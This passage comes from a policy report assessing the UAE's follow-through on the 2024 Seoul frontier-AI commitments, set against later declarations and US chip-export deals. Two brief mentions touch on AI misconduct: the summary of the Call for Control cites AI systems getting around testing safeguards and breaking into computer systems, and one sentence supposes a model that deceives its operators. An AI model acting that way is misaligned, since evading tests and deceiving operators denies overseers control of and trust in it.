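The ministers had recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks for frontier AI and in promoting outside evaluations. Within months, the UAE published a charter for the development and use of AI, whose twelve principles include safety, human oversight, privacy and accountability. Later in 2024 the cabinet approved an official position on international AI policy, whose six principles also include safety. Both documents are statements of values that set no tests or limits for developers and give them no regulator to report to.

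The closest thing the UAE has to a binding rule is a 2023 regulation that predates the Statement and applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws. It protects personal data processed by autonomous systems, but would not address a model that could help someone make a weapon. There is also no public sign of a government programme to have outsiders test G42's or TII's models. None of this breaks the Statement, but there is little public evidence that the UAE has acted on the role it recognised.

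Other signatories did more, though mostly not because of Seoul. Since August 2025 an EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. Member states gave the law final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met. South Korea's AI law, which includes safety duties for very large models, took effect in January 2026. The 27 countries and the EU did not produce anything like a common framework.

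The UAE has done even less on cooperation between safety institutes. It does not appear to have set up a national AI safety institute. Microsoft and G42 launched a foundation for responsible AI in Abu Dhabi in early 2025, but it has corporate backers and is not a government body that tests models. The UAE was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, and it does not appear to have joined since.

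A country that had signed only the Ministerial Statement could evidently join the network. Kenya became a founding member even though the UK government text that proposed the network does not list it among the parties. The UAE was not invited to the leaders' session in Seoul, from which the network grew, but Kenya's membership makes that a weak excuse for not joining. The UAE could also have cooperated through a university or through TII, as the Statement allowed, and some of that work may have happened without publicity.

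The network is one of the better results of the summit. Its members have run joint tests of models, and it has continued under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The UAE took part in the international scientific report. Governments nominated experts to a panel that advised the writers, and the UAE nominated Marwan Alserkal, an official in the cabinet affairs ministry. The panel commented on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the writing team remained responsible for the content, so a seat on the panel was a modest contribution. The signatories followed through on the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, although the United States declined to back the second.

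The ministers did not meet their goal of developing proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit in February 2025. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on thresholds in 2024, but the signatories presented no agreed proposals in Paris, and no UAE proposal is known. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 months later that a new declaration arranged by France still contained no shared risk limits.

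This failure matters more than the others because outsiders could have compared developers' own thresholds with any that governments had agreed. G42's two thresholds are the only ones known to have come out of the UAE.

### The declarations that followed

The UAE signed more texts after the Seoul statement, but their subjects differ so much that the number of signatures is very weak evidence of how interested it is in severe risks.

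| Date | Text | UAE signed? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| January 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | Yes | Supply chains for AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Probably | Spreading the benefits of AI |
| June 2026 | Joint statement on AI opportunity | Yes | Innovation, investment and exports |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Yes | Severe risks |
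| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | No | Severe risks |
| 10 November 2026 | Child-safety declaration | Yes | Children's rights and safety |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Yes | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

France lists the UAE as a signatory of the statement from its AI summit, which the Seoul ministers had treated as their deadline. Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025) reports that the statement asked for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Safety is one item in that list, and the statement's priorities were access, jobs and the environment. The United States and the UK, co-host of the Seoul summit, declined to sign.

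The UAE probably signed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi a year later, though this is not certain. Whether it signed makes little difference to the assessment, because the declaration is voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI more widely.

The UAE joined *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list includes its foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, along with leaders or ministers from 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission. One more country had joined by the next day, bringing the total to 21 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, and TradeArabia's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported this in the Gulf.

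The Call opens with recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

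The Call asks for much more than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which did not ask for mandatory testing. The institution it proposes would act when a model crosses a threshold, but governments have not yet agreed on any thresholds. The UAE is also asking companies for safety protocols, although its own institute, TII, has not published the one it promised in 2024. The Call does not bind the UAE, because its signatories "call for" these measures but do not commit to carrying them out.

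Seven weeks later, the UAE was not among the signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which took the same ideas further. Governments and AI companies agreed the declaration on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories said they would publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The UAE, G42 and TII are on neither list.

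The UAE did not sign the declaration, but this does not show that it refused. About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, and it is not known whether he invited the UAE. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Bahrain did, however, so it was possible for a Gulf state to sign.

The next day the UAE joined a declaration on protecting children at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) presented it as an AI safety declaration and reported a warning at the forum that children must never be exposed to untested AI models. The text is probably the Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), which the forum launched that day. If so, AI is a small part of the declaration. Its opening paragraphs cover child mortality, hunger, displacement and the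 first thousand days of life, and mention technology when describing the risks of unsafe digital environments. These harms are different from the ones the ministers had described in Seoul.

The remaining texts belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The UAE signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in Abu Dhabi on 14 January 2026, bringing the number of signatories to nine (Ghaith, 2026, *UAE formally joins Pax Silica tech alliance in boost to AI sector*). Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* describes the declaration as non-binding.

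In June the UAE signed another joint statement at the group's second summit in Washington. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) summarises the statement's contents as pro-innovation regulation, cross-border venture capital, more computing power and joint exports of AI technology. G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX travelled with the UAE delegation.

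The smaller San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 had ten signatories. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it protects technology that a hostile state could steal or acquire for military, intelligence or economic advantage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted that the declaration leaves open how they will implement it.

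"Security" in this declaration means keeping technology away from rivals. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The account is partisan, but it is right that the declaration is about who gets the technology.

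### What Washington asked for

The UAE's dealings with the United States over the same period involved far more money. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave both governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. American officials worried mainly that advanced technology, including model weights, would leak to China through Abu Dhabi. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that May that one option for protecting the weights was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of a data centre with tightly restricted access.

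In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and US governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build it and American companies would operate data centres there. In return, the UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

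In February 2026 G42 proposed using cryptographic tracking to show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. This would give more oversight than periodic audits. Middle East AI News reported that G42 pitched the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. In July the United States raised the UAE's status under its export rules. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

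Al Kaissi's claim is plausible if security means custody of the hardware, but custody doesn't necessarily make the models any safer. Even if G42's tracking worked perfectly, and an American official could confirm that every chip was in Abu Dhabi with an approved customer, that customer could still train a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or one that deceives its operators. The tracking system wouldn't detect either problem, because that requires testing the model.

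Guarding a model's weights has more to do with safety, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But a well-guarded model can still be dangerous when its owner or paying users use it.

Chip tracking might later become useful for safety. If governments agreed to limit or inspect the training of very powerful models, inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of chips were, and a country that already tracked its chips would be easy to inspect. G42's system would have to serve a new purpose, since G42 pitched it as a way for Pax Silica countries to monitor the use of American technology.

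### Shared rules or access to chips?

One view is that the UAE has a stake in international rules. Three days after the San Francisco Declaration, The National's editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) called a "multi-pronged, multinational approach to regulation" essential. The National is an Abu Dhabi paper and so not a neutral source, but the UAE has clear reasons to want such rules. It plans to host some of the largest data centres in the world, which will run models made by foreign companies. If one of those models causes a disaster, the UAE could share the blame and the damage. It is also too small to set rules by itself, so it gains from an institution in which countries other than the US and China have a say.

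The best evidence for this view is that the UAE signed the Call for Control. The UAE depends on American permission for its chips, and the United States is not among the signatories. A government that cared only about pleasing Washington could easily have declined to sign. The UAE signed two months after its export status improved, when it arguably had less need to advertise its good behaviour.

The rival view is that the UAE signs safety texts, a small concession, to earn trust that will help it obtain investment and chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the underlying bargain in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2024: Gulf states with capital and energy want advanced American chips, and Washington can use that demand to draw them away from China.

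The case that the UAE signed to improve its reputation rests on where it put its effort afterward. When the US government asked for safeguards on chips, the UAE and G42 gave binding assurances, and the response also included changes to national rules and a technical system for continuous monitoring. On the Seoul ministers' goals for dangerous models, the UAE's response was a charter of principles and a seat on an advisory panel. The UAE also signed a statement supporting pro-innovation regulation in June 2026 and a call for mandatory testing in September. A government could sincerely want both, but one that signs whatever improves its reputation would act the same way.

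Pax Silica does not fit neatly into either view. Middle East AI News argues that the UAE joined early to shape supply-chain rules before others fixed them. That is a stake in shared rules, but the rules are about access to technology. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, which suggests that members may have less influence over it than they hope.

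The second view explains more of the record so far because it accounts for the difference in effort. It explains the Call less well, although signing carried little risk for the UAE because close American partners such as Australia, Germany and Singapore signed too, and the text commits nobody to act. The two motives are also compatible, since a state can want chips and worry about what people will run on them.

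More declarations would not settle the matter, since both views predict them. A national safety institute would also be ambiguous evidence if it mainly certified data centres for American suppliers. Better evidence would be something burdensome that the US government had not asked for, such as a law requiring G42 and TII to let independent evaluators test their models before release, or a public body that published results embarrassing to either of them. The texts of the US–UAE agreements would also help. If the UAE had pressed not only for chips but also for tests of dangerous abilities in the models that run on its campus, that would be strong evidence for the first view.
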